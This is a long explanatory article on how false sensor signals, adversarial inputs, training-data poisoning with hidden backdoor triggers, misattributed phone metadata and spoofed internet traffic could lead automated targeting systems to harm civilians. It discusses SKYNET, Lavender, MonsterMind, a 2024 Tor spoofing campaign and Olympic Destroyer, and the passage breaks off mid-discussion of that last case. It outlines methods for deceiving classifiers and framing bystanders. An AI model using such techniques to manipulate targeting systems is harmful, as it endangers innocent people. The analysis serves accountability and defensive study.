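# How false network traffic and sensor signals could make automated weapons target innocent people, and who is responsible

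## What does it mean to trick an automated weapon into targeting an innocent person?

Armed forces use targeting systems, software that finds, identifies and ranks possible targets from data such as camera images, radar returns, phone records and internet traffic. Someone who can falsify that data may be able to make the system label a harmless person or object as a threat, which engineers call a false positive. The deployer is the party that fields and uses the system, and the deceiver, called the "adversary" in some legal texts, is the party that supplies the false data.

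Jonathan Kwik, who researches international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, invented such a case for the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army, Alpha, occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns shoot dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. Investigators find that the only link between the dead is that each was holding a toy turtle that a vendor had been giving away. A media outcry forces Alpha to retire all its sentry guns. Weeks later Alpha works out that its enemy, Beta, had printed the turtles with a shell pattern that made the guns' software label every turtle as a rifle, then smuggled them into town.

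The story is fiction, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did 3D-print a turtle that a Google image classifier labelled "rifle". The guns' software is a learned classifier, a program that uses patterns found in training data to assign labels such as "threat" or "civilian". The turtle is an adversarial input, an object, image or signal designed to make a learned classifier give a wrong label. Nobody in the story breaks into the guns, and no part of them wears out or jams. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, observed that until recently hardly anyone considered such deliberate exploitation of a weapon's AI a serious possibility.

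### From data to strike

Armies divide a targeting decision in different ways. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) lists target development, validation, engagement and post-strike assessment. A finer division into six steps makes it easier to see where false data could enter. The steps are collecting data, detecting something, identifying it, selecting it as a target, striking, and assessing the result.

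Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes combining military data with civilian, biometric, social-media and commercial data. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) says an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers built and tested it for. An opponent can undermine any of these qualities. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of a robot scout that gets its location from a nearby cell tower. An enemy sends it false information through the tower, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

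Detection means picking something out of the background, such as a moving shape or a radar return, and a false signal can make an object appear where none exists. Identification means labeling the object, and this is the step that failed with the turtles. Both steps can also fail when no one is trying to deceive the system. Popular Science reports that in October 2020 a sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that it said could tell military from civilian vehicles, but the same video showed a tree and a person walking in a parking lot marked as identical targets.

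Selection is the choice of a particular person, object or group to engage. It depends on the label and on other estimates, such as how many civilians are nearby. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UNIDIR report on data failures in military systems, described to Popular Science a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on that rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they might not have time to check. He uses the term "cascading effects" for this process, in which each later step relies on an early error as if it were fact.

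During the strike, false or missing guidance signals can send a munition to the wrong place. The final step, assessment, should expose the mistake. In Kwik's story it does, because the dead are plainly villagers, but the investigators still need weeks to find the cause. An assessment that relied on the guns' own labels would have recorded the dozens of dead villagers as riflemen.

Some interference happens before any of these steps, while developers are still training the software. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) therefore covers a longer sequence of steps: the creation, collection, organisation and use of data.

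### Jamming, spoofing, tampering and takeover

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain separately among many possible causes of failure. They are worth distinguishing because they affect the weapon in different ways and leave the deceiver with very different amounts of control over what happens next.

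Jamming takes data away by drowning out a radar return, a satellite-positioning signal or the radio link between a drone and its pilot with noise. That alone seldom points a weapon at a chosen bystander, but it can disconnect the person who would have called off the strike, leaving nobody in a position to notice if the remaining data are false. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 could adjust their flight path, identify targets and detonate even after losing the pilot's signal.

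Spoofing means sending a system a false signal or message that it accepts as genuine, such as the fake cell-tower data in the scout example. Adversarial inputs such as the turtle are similar, except that the camera records the turtle accurately and the error arises only when the classifier labels the image. This difference does not matter to the person holding the turtle, but it means that checking whether a signal is authentic would not have helped Alpha.

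Tampering changes the trained system itself, usually through data poisoning, in which the deceiver alters training data so that the finished system makes errors. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, illustrates this with soldiers who burst into a building to seize an insurgent leader. They rush to the middle of a red-carpeted foyer without looking around, and bodyguards standing in plain sight shoot them. The insurgents had slipped a line into the training programme telling soldiers always to do this in red-carpeted rooms. Real recruits would have questioned the instruction, but a learned classifier learns whatever patterns its training data contain. The soldiers' commander could not have spotted the problem, because no earlier mission had included a red carpet. A hidden fault like this, introduced by poisoning and appearing only when a chosen trigger is present, is called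 a backdoor.

A deceiver can sometimes poison training data without breaking into the developer's systems, because some developers use open data from the internet or pay outside workers to label it. Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data when developing drone capabilities.

In a takeover, the kind of attack most familiar from films, a hacker seizes the weapon's controls and aims it. The hacker then uses the weapon much as a soldier would use a captured enemy tank.

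William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, describes a similar scale in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). At one end, a state takes complete control of an incoming missile. At the other, it deflects the missile without choosing where it lands. Boothby places interference with the weapon's AI between the two and expects many of these cases to be hard to classify.

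### Influence without control

Spoofing and tampering belong in that middle region. Beta wanted Alpha's guns to kill villagers, and they did. But Beta supplied only one false fact and could not aim the guns, switch them on or make them stop. Alpha had chosen where to put them and had set them to fire at people who carried rifles. The plan also depended on villagers accepting the turtles and carrying them past the guns.

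A deceiver may not know why a trick works. In one variant in Kwik's Lieber Institute article, Beta's soldiers wear sunglasses that cause an autonomous tank to classify them as Red Cross staff. Beta's technicians have no access to the tank, so they never learn which label it assigned. They can only see that their soldiers walk past it unharmed.

Poisoning gives the deceiver even less control, because time passes between the tampering and the weapon's use. Kwik considers someone who makes a system more likely to fire by inflating its confidence in its own labels, when the deployer will not use the system until next month and will decide where to send it, if anywhere. Of the ways to tamper with a system, a backdoor comes closest to giving the deceiver control, since they can choose when to show the trigger, and one trigger may work on a whole fleet if it runs on the same compromised model. But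 the deployer must first have put the weapon where it can detect the trigger.

At the other extreme, an opponent inserts an intruder into a drone swarm to send spoofed messages to the other drones. The behaviour of a decentralised swarm emerges from many small interactions, and Kwik argues that in the worst case neither side could predict the outcome.

This partial influence is what makes the subject legally awkward. Both sides can plausibly say that they lacked control when the civilians died.

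### Weapons that fire and systems that advise

The sentry guns are autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Such weapons have existed for decades. Just Security cites Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

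A decision-support system, by contrast, recommends targets to a person, who decides. Assaad and Dorsey discuss Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza, and the American Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video before its operators found they could use it for targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also distinguishes weapons with varying degrees of autonomy from AI that informs decisions about whom or what to attack.

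The boundary between autonomous and human-controlled weapons depends on policy as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its users, according to Just Security, have required an operator to approve each engagement. The terms are also unsettled. In June 2026, the White House ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in November that opposition from the United States and Russia had kept a UN conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

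A deceiver may need only a wrong label to make an autonomous weapon target an innocent person, but a decision-support system's false recommendation must also get past a human operator. The operator will sometimes be a solid safeguard, but often sees only what the system displays. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked in Popular Science how a soldier can judge a machine's recommendation without any idea why the machine made it.

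### Two directions of error

A false negative, the reverse of a false positive, occurs when the system fails to label a real threat as a threat. Deceivers can use false negatives to hide. For example, a uniform patch that hides soldiers from an enemy's classifier works as camouflage. Most deception of this kind endangers no civilians.

False negatives can kill innocent people as well as false positives. In Holland Michel's example, the drone fails to register that civilians are there, and the soldiers fire at something else with the civilians beside it. Kwik describes the reverse trick, in which a deceiver makes a system register dozens of imaginary civilians around a military target so that it cancels the strike.

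### The rules that protect civilians

In an armed conflict, the law of war's strictest protections for civilians apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to verify targets and take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders keep these duties whatever technology they use.

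The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false transmissions, as long as they break none of its other rules. But Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians by Beta.

### Why anyone would want civilians hit

One reason to do this is to discredit the opponent. Civilian deaths damage an occupier's standing, and Kwik suggests in a Lieber Institute article that they damage it more when the occupier's own guns seem to have malfunctioned. The method is also cheap, since Beta needed a 3D printer and a capable technical team but no advanced weapons. Ruben Gallego, a US senator, raised a similar concern in a letter to the defence secretary in June 2026. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after an incident that harmed civilians there, and Gallego (2026) argued that this gives foreign adversaries a reason to trigger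 one on purpose. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger. His letter cites no case in which an adversary has done this.

A deceiver may instead want the deployer to stop using the weapon. Almost any error will do, because a deployer that no longer trusts a system, or doubts that it can use the system lawfully, may withdraw it, as Alpha did. Random errors are also easier to cause than specific ones, so a deceiver with this aim needs little precision and may give little thought to who gets hurt.

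A deceiver who diverts fire from a tank to a bus shows the same indifference. Kwik gives an example from the Second World War, when Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably did not want English homes destroyed, but they wanted the bombs to miss military targets, and the bombs had to land somewhere. This is the only real case among these examples, and it involved human planners rather than software, which suggests that the motive existed long before automated weapons.

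Finally, the deceiver may want somebody else's weapon to kill a particular person. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of parts of the law of war, provides for interference that directs a weapon at a target "of his/her choice", which does not exclude an individual person. This aim is probably the hardest of these to achieve with an object like the turtle. Kwik argues that, in general, the more specific the result a deceiver wants, the less they can rely on getting it, and a classifier that looks for rifles cannot tell one villager from another. A system that tracks individuals, for example by their phones, does tell people apart, and a deceiver could try to exploit that.

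## How can phone data mark the wrong person as a threat?

To route calls, a mobile phone network has to track roughly where every phone is. It also records who called whom, when and for how long. Engineers call this metadata, meaning data about a communication without its content, and armies and intelligence agencies use it to find people. The Intercept (2015) quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), as saying "we kill people based on metadata".

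Phone data can lead to the wrong person in two ways. Software can pick out a harmless person's phone because its records look like a militant's, or it can correctly identify a militant's phone while somebody else is carrying it. Leaked NSA documents and former drone operators' accounts provide evidence about both errors, mostly from cases where nobody was trying to frame anyone.

### From call records to a score

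One cell tower gives a phone's rough location, and comparing several towers narrows it down. In *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explained that a drone can also carry a device that imitates a tower and uses the strength of a phone's signal to estimate how far away the phone is.

A phone network locates a SIM card or a handset, each of which has its own identifying number. The computer scientist Christian Grothoff and the journalist J.M. Porup pointed out in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) that when people swap SIM cards to avoid surveillance, the network can still recognise their handset. NSA analysts call these identifiers "selectors". Linking a selector to a person requires an inference, which is sometimes wrong.

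Nobody can read the records of millions of phones, so software condenses them into numbers called features, which each summarise one aspect of how someone uses a phone. A month of records might become the number of towers a phone has used, its outgoing calls per day, its nights away from home and its changes of SIM card. The NSA documents that The Intercept published mention "excessive SIM or handset swapping", phones that only receive calls, overnight trips and visits to airports. They also include questions about contacts, such as whom a traveller calls on arriving in a city.

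A program then combines the features into a score. It can rate a phone as suspicious because the phone has called, or travelled with, one that was already suspicious. It can also do so because the phone's owner behaves like known militants, even if the owner has never been in touch with them. Either way, someone has to choose the score above which the system flags a phone. Raising that threshold means the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more real militants.

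### The NSA's search for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a secret presentation from June 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden later leaked, describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. NSA analysts knew of seven phones that they believed belonged to such couriers, and had records from about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They compared 80 features of each phone to find any among the 55 million that behaved like the seven. They deliberately did not follow chains of calls outward from known suspects.

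The analysts' first method averaged the seven couriers' features and scored every other phone by its similarity to that average. It worked badly because the analysts would have had to flag a fifth of everyone else to catch half of the couriers.

They did much better with a random forest, a common type of classifier that combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone uses more than 30 towers a month and, if so, whether it makes fewer than one call a day. The training program picks the questions that best separate the courier phones from the rest. A single tree tends to fit quirks of its training examples, so the program builds each tree from a different random part of the data and averages the trees' answers. If 80 trees out of 100 label a phone as a courier's, its score is 0.8.

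To test the forest, the analysts held back one courier phone, trained on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked whether the forest could find the missing one. They repeated this for each of the seven, comparing it with 100,000 randomly chosen phones that they assumed all belonged to innocent people. When they set the threshold so that the forest missed half of the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and added the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns to the training data. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent phones flagged, fell to 0.008%.

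The table compares the methods when each misses half of the couriers. The last column multiplies the rate by 55 million.

| Method | False-positive rate | Innocent phones flagged out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Average courier, outgoing activity only | 43% | 23.7 million |
| Random forest, outgoing activity only | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

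Grothoff and Porup applied the lowest false-positive rate to Pakistan's whole population and estimated that 15,000 people would be wrongly flagged. The NSA had scored only 55 million phones, so 4,400 is the better estimate.

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore as probably belonging to Ahmad Zaidan. Zaidan was the Islamabad bureau chief of the news network Al Jazeera and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide lists his employer but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. His job took him to the places couriers went and put him in touch with the people they served, so his phone records looked like a courier's without anyone having to falsify them.

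Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorist watch list, so suspicion of him probably did not begin with SKYNET. The NSA declined to explain the listing.

### What was wrong with the test

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment of its own accuracy was "ridiculously optimistic". His harshest criticism applied only if the analysts had tested the system on the same records they had trained it on, and the slides indicate that they held each courier back from training in turn for testing. His other objections still apply. He told SC Magazine, in milder terms, that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

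With only seven couriers, finding three or four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 10% and 90%. The seven also came from one known group, and another slide shows that their phone habits mostly clustered together. The test therefore measured how well a forest trained on six couriers could find their colleague. Ball expected the forest to overlook militants who behaved differently from these seven.

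The false-positive rate is based on a larger sample, but 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight phones. Grothoff and Porup also argued that sampling 100,000 people at random breaks up ordinary social networks by leaving out most people's friends and relatives, while the couriers remain connected to one another. This would make the couriers look more unusual than they are. The objection is weaker against a system that did not follow call chains, although the analysts said they could measure aspects of each phone's social network.

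The analysts had one piece of evidence from outside the test. When they ran the final version on all 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 with the highest scores. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the forest was detecting something. But this result measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, and an innocent person whom the agency already suspected would count as a success. The presentation counts Zaidan as one such success. The extra training phones have a similar weakness, since a number could qualify partly by appearing in a report about couriers. Someone who could influence those reports could therefore poison the training data.

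### Why a low error rate can still mean a bad list

Whether 0.008% is a good rate depends on how many couriers there are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers. The forest would flag 50 of those and 4,400 innocent people's phones, so about 99% of the phones it flags would belong to innocent people. At the 0.18% rate, only about one flagged phone in 2,000 would belong to a courier.

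When the people being sought are very rare, even a small error rate applied to everybody else produces more false alarms than real finds. This is called the base-rate problem. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone adds more false alarms, and Ball estimated that catching one more real militant this way would mean accepting many thousands of additional false positives.

George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that an agency could avoid much of this by applying the classifier only to people already close to known suspects. Real militants are less rare in that group, so a much smaller share of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose the same 100 couriers are among 10,000 people with some connection to suspects. At the 0.18% rate, the system would flag 50 couriers and about 18 innocent people. In practice it would probably flag more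 innocent people, because a courier's relatives and neighbours may travel and make calls much as the courier does. Narrowing the search also gives a deceiver a different target, because a faked contact with a suspect can move an innocent person into the group being searched, where militants are much more common.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Grothoff and Porup's title suggests that SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people, but they acknowledge in the article that they do not know what happened after the system flagged someone. They cite estimates that drone strikes killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan from 2004 onward, including militants. Even at the lowest error rate, SKYNET could have wrongly flagged 4,400 people, which is more than that entire death toll, so it is unlikely that the United States killed everyone the system could have wrongly flagged.

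Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* said it was much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources of intelligence for human analysts and commanders. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that he expected people to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* said the slides may describe an early version that the NSA later changed or abandoned.

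Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly connected the score to such a list, and noted that he had not alleged that the United States had targeted a single person on the SKYNET list. His co-plaintiff Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist who had survived five bombings in Syria, lost on appeal in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) because the D.C. Circuit found that he had not plausibly shown that any of the bombings was American and aimed at him. The plaintiffs had only public information about a secret programme, so these rulings do not establish how the NSA used its scores.

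Even if SKYNET was only advisory, a false score could still do harm by determining whom analysts looked at next and affecting how they interpreted whatever else they found. Just Security warned that doubt about a person's status can enter such a process at many points, and that people cannot easily protect themselves when ordinary behaviour, such as sharing a phone or visiting a nearby city, may count against them.

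### The phone and the person holding it

The evidence connecting phone data with strikes is stronger for location tracking. The Intercept (2014) interviewed an anonymous former drone operator from the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, who said, "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones." According to the operator, the NSA would locate a suspect's SIM card or handset, and the military would then launch a drone strike or night raid against whoever had it.

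Tracking equipment on a drone could locate a phone to within 30 feet. A drone's camera then watched the location before the strike. This showed that somebody was there, but not necessarily who it was. The former operator said the NSA unit doing the tracking sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the intended target was holding the phone.

Militants had learned about the tracking. Some had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their identity, and some Taliban leaders would collect everyone's cards at a meeting, mix them in a bag and hand them out again at random. Other targets did not know anyone was tracking them and lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. In both situations, the agency could locate the SIM card it was tracking but mistake the person carrying it for the target.

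A strike required at least two sources of intelligence, which should have helped prevent such mistakes, but according to the former operator, both often came from the NSA. Two sources protect against error only if they can fail independently. If both depend on the same phone, one mistake about who carries it can make both wrong. He estimated that signals intelligence triggered almost 90% of the operations he had worked on against high-value targets in Afghanistan.

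A spokesperson for the National Security Council replied that US assessments "are not based on a single piece of information", but would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human sources. Documents from Snowden support the description of the tracking technology. A second former operator, Brandon Bryant, said on the record that drone crews had little idea where their intelligence came from, and that targets had begun changing their phones and SIM cards. The claim that innocent people had "absolutely" died because of the method rests mainly on the anonymous operator's account. He also credited the method with killing terrorists and breaking up networks that planted bombs.

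An Afghan case offers firmer evidence because a researcher spoke to people on both sides. On 2 September 2010, US forces in Takhar province killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had given up fighting in 2001 and was working for a parliamentary candidate. They believed he was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor. According to the report excerpts in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), analysts started with a detained relative of Amin's, identified Amin, and mapped a network of phones around him. They then mistakenly concluded that Amin had begun using a SIM card that belonged to Amanullah.

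For *The Takhar attack*, Kate Clark (2011) interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit responsible. She also found the real Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. The military still insisted that the two men were the same person and that it had killed the right man. A senior officer explained that the unit was "not tracking the names" but "targeting the telephones" (quoted in Foust, 2011, *Pretty Unreal*). The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reported that local villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believed the strike had killed ten civilians. Clark argued that the military could have discovered its mistake by watching election coverage on television.

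### Hiding from the system and framing someone else

The Taliban leaders who mixed their SIM cards were trying to stay alive, so they needed only to break the link between each card and its owner. It did not matter to them who was linked to the card afterwards. Framing someone is harder, because the deceiver must create a false link to a chosen person and maintain it long enough for someone to act on it.

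A militant who suspects that the enemy is tracking his phone may get rid of it to hide or to frame someone else. He can throw it away, leave it with a fellow fighter or give it to a neighbour he wants dead. Only the last is framing, but as long as someone keeps using the phone, the tracking system would receive much the same data. Militants are unusually well placed to frame others this way because they already own phones that the other side wants to find. Someone who lends a phone to a child without knowing it is tracked is neither hiding nor framing anyone, but the child is in just as much danger.

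None of these accounts describes a proven case of someone planting a phone or falsifying its records to get an innocent person killed. But they do describe agencies that treated finding a phone as finding a particular person, and people who knew the agencies did this. Those conditions would make such a killing possible.

A deceiver would find it harder to fool a system like SKYNET than to give away a phone. The false records would have to resemble a courier's across many features, and the deceiver would not know the threshold or which features counted most. A contact-based system might be easier to fool, because a few links to the right people could be enough to attract attention. In either case, the deceiver probably would not find out whether the trick had worked until the deployer acted.

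### Why average error rates would not reveal it

Suppose a deceiver gave 1,000 innocent phone users records like a courier's. The forest flagged about half of the real couriers, so assume it would flag half of these users too. Each user's risk of a false flag would rise more than 6,000-fold, from 0.008% to 50%.

The system's overall statistics hardly change. Out of 55 million phones, it used to flag 4,400 innocent ones and now flags about 4,900, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.008% to about 0.0089%.

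Repeating the NSA's test probably wouldn't expose the problem either. A random sample of 100,000 phones would contain about two of the 1,000 victims, and the test would produce about nine false positives instead of eight. Chance alone would often move the result by three in either direction, so the deployer could truthfully report that the system was as accurate as before. An error rate averages over everyone, so it is a poor guide to the danger facing people whom someone has singled out.

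About one in ten of the innocent phones on the list would now be there because of the deceiver. An analyst could not tell which ones from the scores alone.

### Lavender

Press reports link Lavender, the Israeli decision-support system, to strikes far more directly than any known evidence links SKYNET to them. In *'Lavender'*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used the system to mark people in Gaza as suspects. Anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the number marked reached 37,000, including low-ranking members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

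Abraham's sources described several mistakes involving phones. Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants, which is similar to SKYNET's mistake with Zaidan. It also sometimes flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative, much like the drone operators' problem with borrowed phones.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software brought together information about suspected militants, but they dispute whether it also identified them and how seriously anyone checked.

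Abraham's sources said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender to be about 90% accurate. That means one in ten of the people marked was not a militant, which would be 3,700 out of 37,000. This 10% error rate can't be compared directly with the NSA's rates, which were shares of all innocent phones. As a share of Gaza's population of roughly 2.3 million, 3,700 mistakes would be about 0.16%, close to the higher of the NSA's two rates. Lavender's list would still have had a much smaller share of innocent people than SKYNET's probably would, because militants made up a far larger part of the population it searched.

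A sample check like this would also miss most attempts to frame innocent people. If someone had used false data to make the system mark another 100 innocent people, its error rate would have risen from 10% to about 10.2%.

### When other people's behaviour counts against you

Newer systems can combine phone records with many other kinds of data. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man called Christo through such a system. Airwars says militaries already use the technologies in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

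Christo comes to the army's attention when a phone enters an area the army is monitoring and sends a text message. An automatic translation contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms registration data show that the SIM card is registered to Christo, but not who is carrying the phone. The system then gives him a risk score from 1 to 10, based on his calls, location, social media activity and other data. He scores seven, the minimum for being classified as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the result.

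Christo controls only some of the evidence in his file. His telecoms provider has recorded six outgoing calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him travelling near one of its bases three times. The file also includes things other people did: about 20% of his Instagram followers belong to that army, and some of its personnel liked two of his Facebook posts. A deceiver could add followers and likes without touching Christo's phone, and he might not notice. The outgoing calls would be harder to fake, because they would have to come from his phone or SIM card, or from altered records.

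## Can faked internet traffic turn an automatic counterattack on a bystander?

The NSA's courier search produced a list of phones, and people decided what to do with it. In a 2014 Wired interview with the journalist James Bamford, Edward Snowden described another NSA program, code-named MonsterMind, that would have found target computers and attacked them without human involvement. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the interview at length.

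MonsterMind would have watched internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign cyberattack was starting, and blocked the attack from entering the United States. Other programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also have counterattacked automatically. Snowden objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make it look as if Russia was responsible, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

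Much of this remains unconfirmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that Snowden said MonsterMind was still in development when he left his NSA work in 2013, and that the agency declined to comment on the specifics. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, an AFP story, attributed the disclosure to a leaked document, but the Wired passage relies on what Snowden told Bamford. Zetter (2014) wrote in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* that it was unclear whether the program existed.

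Snowden also didn't say what firing back would involve. Zetter pointed out that it could mean disabling the attacking computer or only the malicious software on it. A wrongly targeted hospital might not notice if only the malicious software were disabled.

### What an address proves

Data cross the internet in small packets. The sender labels each packet with the address of the computer it is going to and a return address. A network can deliver a packet with a false return address, just as a post office can deliver a letter with one. Internet providers can check their customers' outgoing packets and discard any whose return address isn't the customer's. But some hosting companies still don't, as a server operator complained in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), a mailing-list discussion.

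A two-way connection is better evidence of where traffic comes from. To open one, the first computer sends a packet, the second replies to the return address, and the first confirms with a number from that reply. If a deceiver puts a hospital's return address on the opening packet, the reply goes to the hospital and the deceiver normally never sees the number. A completed connection therefore shows that replies were reaching the hospital's address, or someone able to intercept them on the way, but it does not show who controlled the hospital's computer.

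The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Zetter that one sign of an attack is hundreds or thousands of flows of traffic starting from one place and heading for one machine. But the apparent source may be faked, because someone who only wants to overwhelm the machine doesn't need a reply from it and so doesn't have to complete a connection.

More often, the address is accurate but the computer's owner is innocent, because attackers commonly take over other people's machines and work through them. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that his own computer might look like the source of an attack without being it, and that if it was the source, someone else might be controlling it.

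Blaze thought the NSA would certainly have taken this into account. Nobody would build such a system without knowing that attackers hide behind innocent users' machines, he said, "because that's how pretty much all attacks work". But the NSA's engineers can know this and still not know who is behind a particular attack, and Blaze still considered counterattacks problematic.

A counterattack might not reveal the mistake either. If an attacker had hijacked the hospital's computer, disabling it would stop the hostile traffic, and the system could count this as a success. If the attacker had only faked the hospital's address, the traffic should continue, which would be a clue that the system had hit the wrong target. But an attacker who saw the hospital go offline could remove that clue by stopping the traffic.

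### The framing of the Tor network

In 2024 someone used false source addresses to get innocent computers punished. The target was Tor, a network of thousands of servers, called relays, that hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through several of them. *Defending the Tor network*, a Tor Project account (gus, 2024), describes how the attacker sent packets that appeared to come from relays probing other computers for ways in. The owners of those computers had automated systems that complained to the companies hosting the relays, and some of those companies suspended the relays.

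Some complaints rested on very little evidence. Jonathan Proulx, who works on computing infrastructure at MIT, wrote in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* that one complaint relied on three opening packets. Nobody had shown a two-way connection. Relay operators could not fix the problem on their own machines. Matt Palmer explained in the same discussion that the packets entered the internet somewhere else and never touched the accused server.

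According to OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Attacked the Darknet During U.S. Election* (2024), between 50 and 150 relays temporarily shut down. The complaints began on 20 October, and volunteers and security researchers took until 7 November to trace the false packets and get the source shut off. They still did not know who was responsible. According to a blog post, the hackers wanted to punish people who distribute child sexual abuse material, but experts doubted this.

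Nobody counterattacked the relays, and the Tor Project said its users noticed nothing. But the deceiver only had to supply a false address for other people's automated systems and hasty decisions to cause disruption. A hosting company can restore an account within minutes of discovering its mistake, while repairing a computer after a destructive counterattack could take much longer.

### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

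Investigators of a cyberattack study the malicious software as well as the source addresses, and attackers can falsify both. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer wiped files on computers connected with the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that within days, research teams had found features in the malware that they associated with hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea.

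The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in most programs they produce, listing which tools were used and how many parts each one made. On 13 February researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that this record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. Some of the code for deleting files was also similar.

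Kaspersky has given two slightly different accounts of what happened next. In a public announcement, it said its researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then looked again because the motive and other findings from a site visit to South Korea did not fit. But its technical report, *The devil's in the Rich header*, says the match seemed "too good to be true" and felt from the beginning like a false flag, an attempt to pin the attack on someone else.

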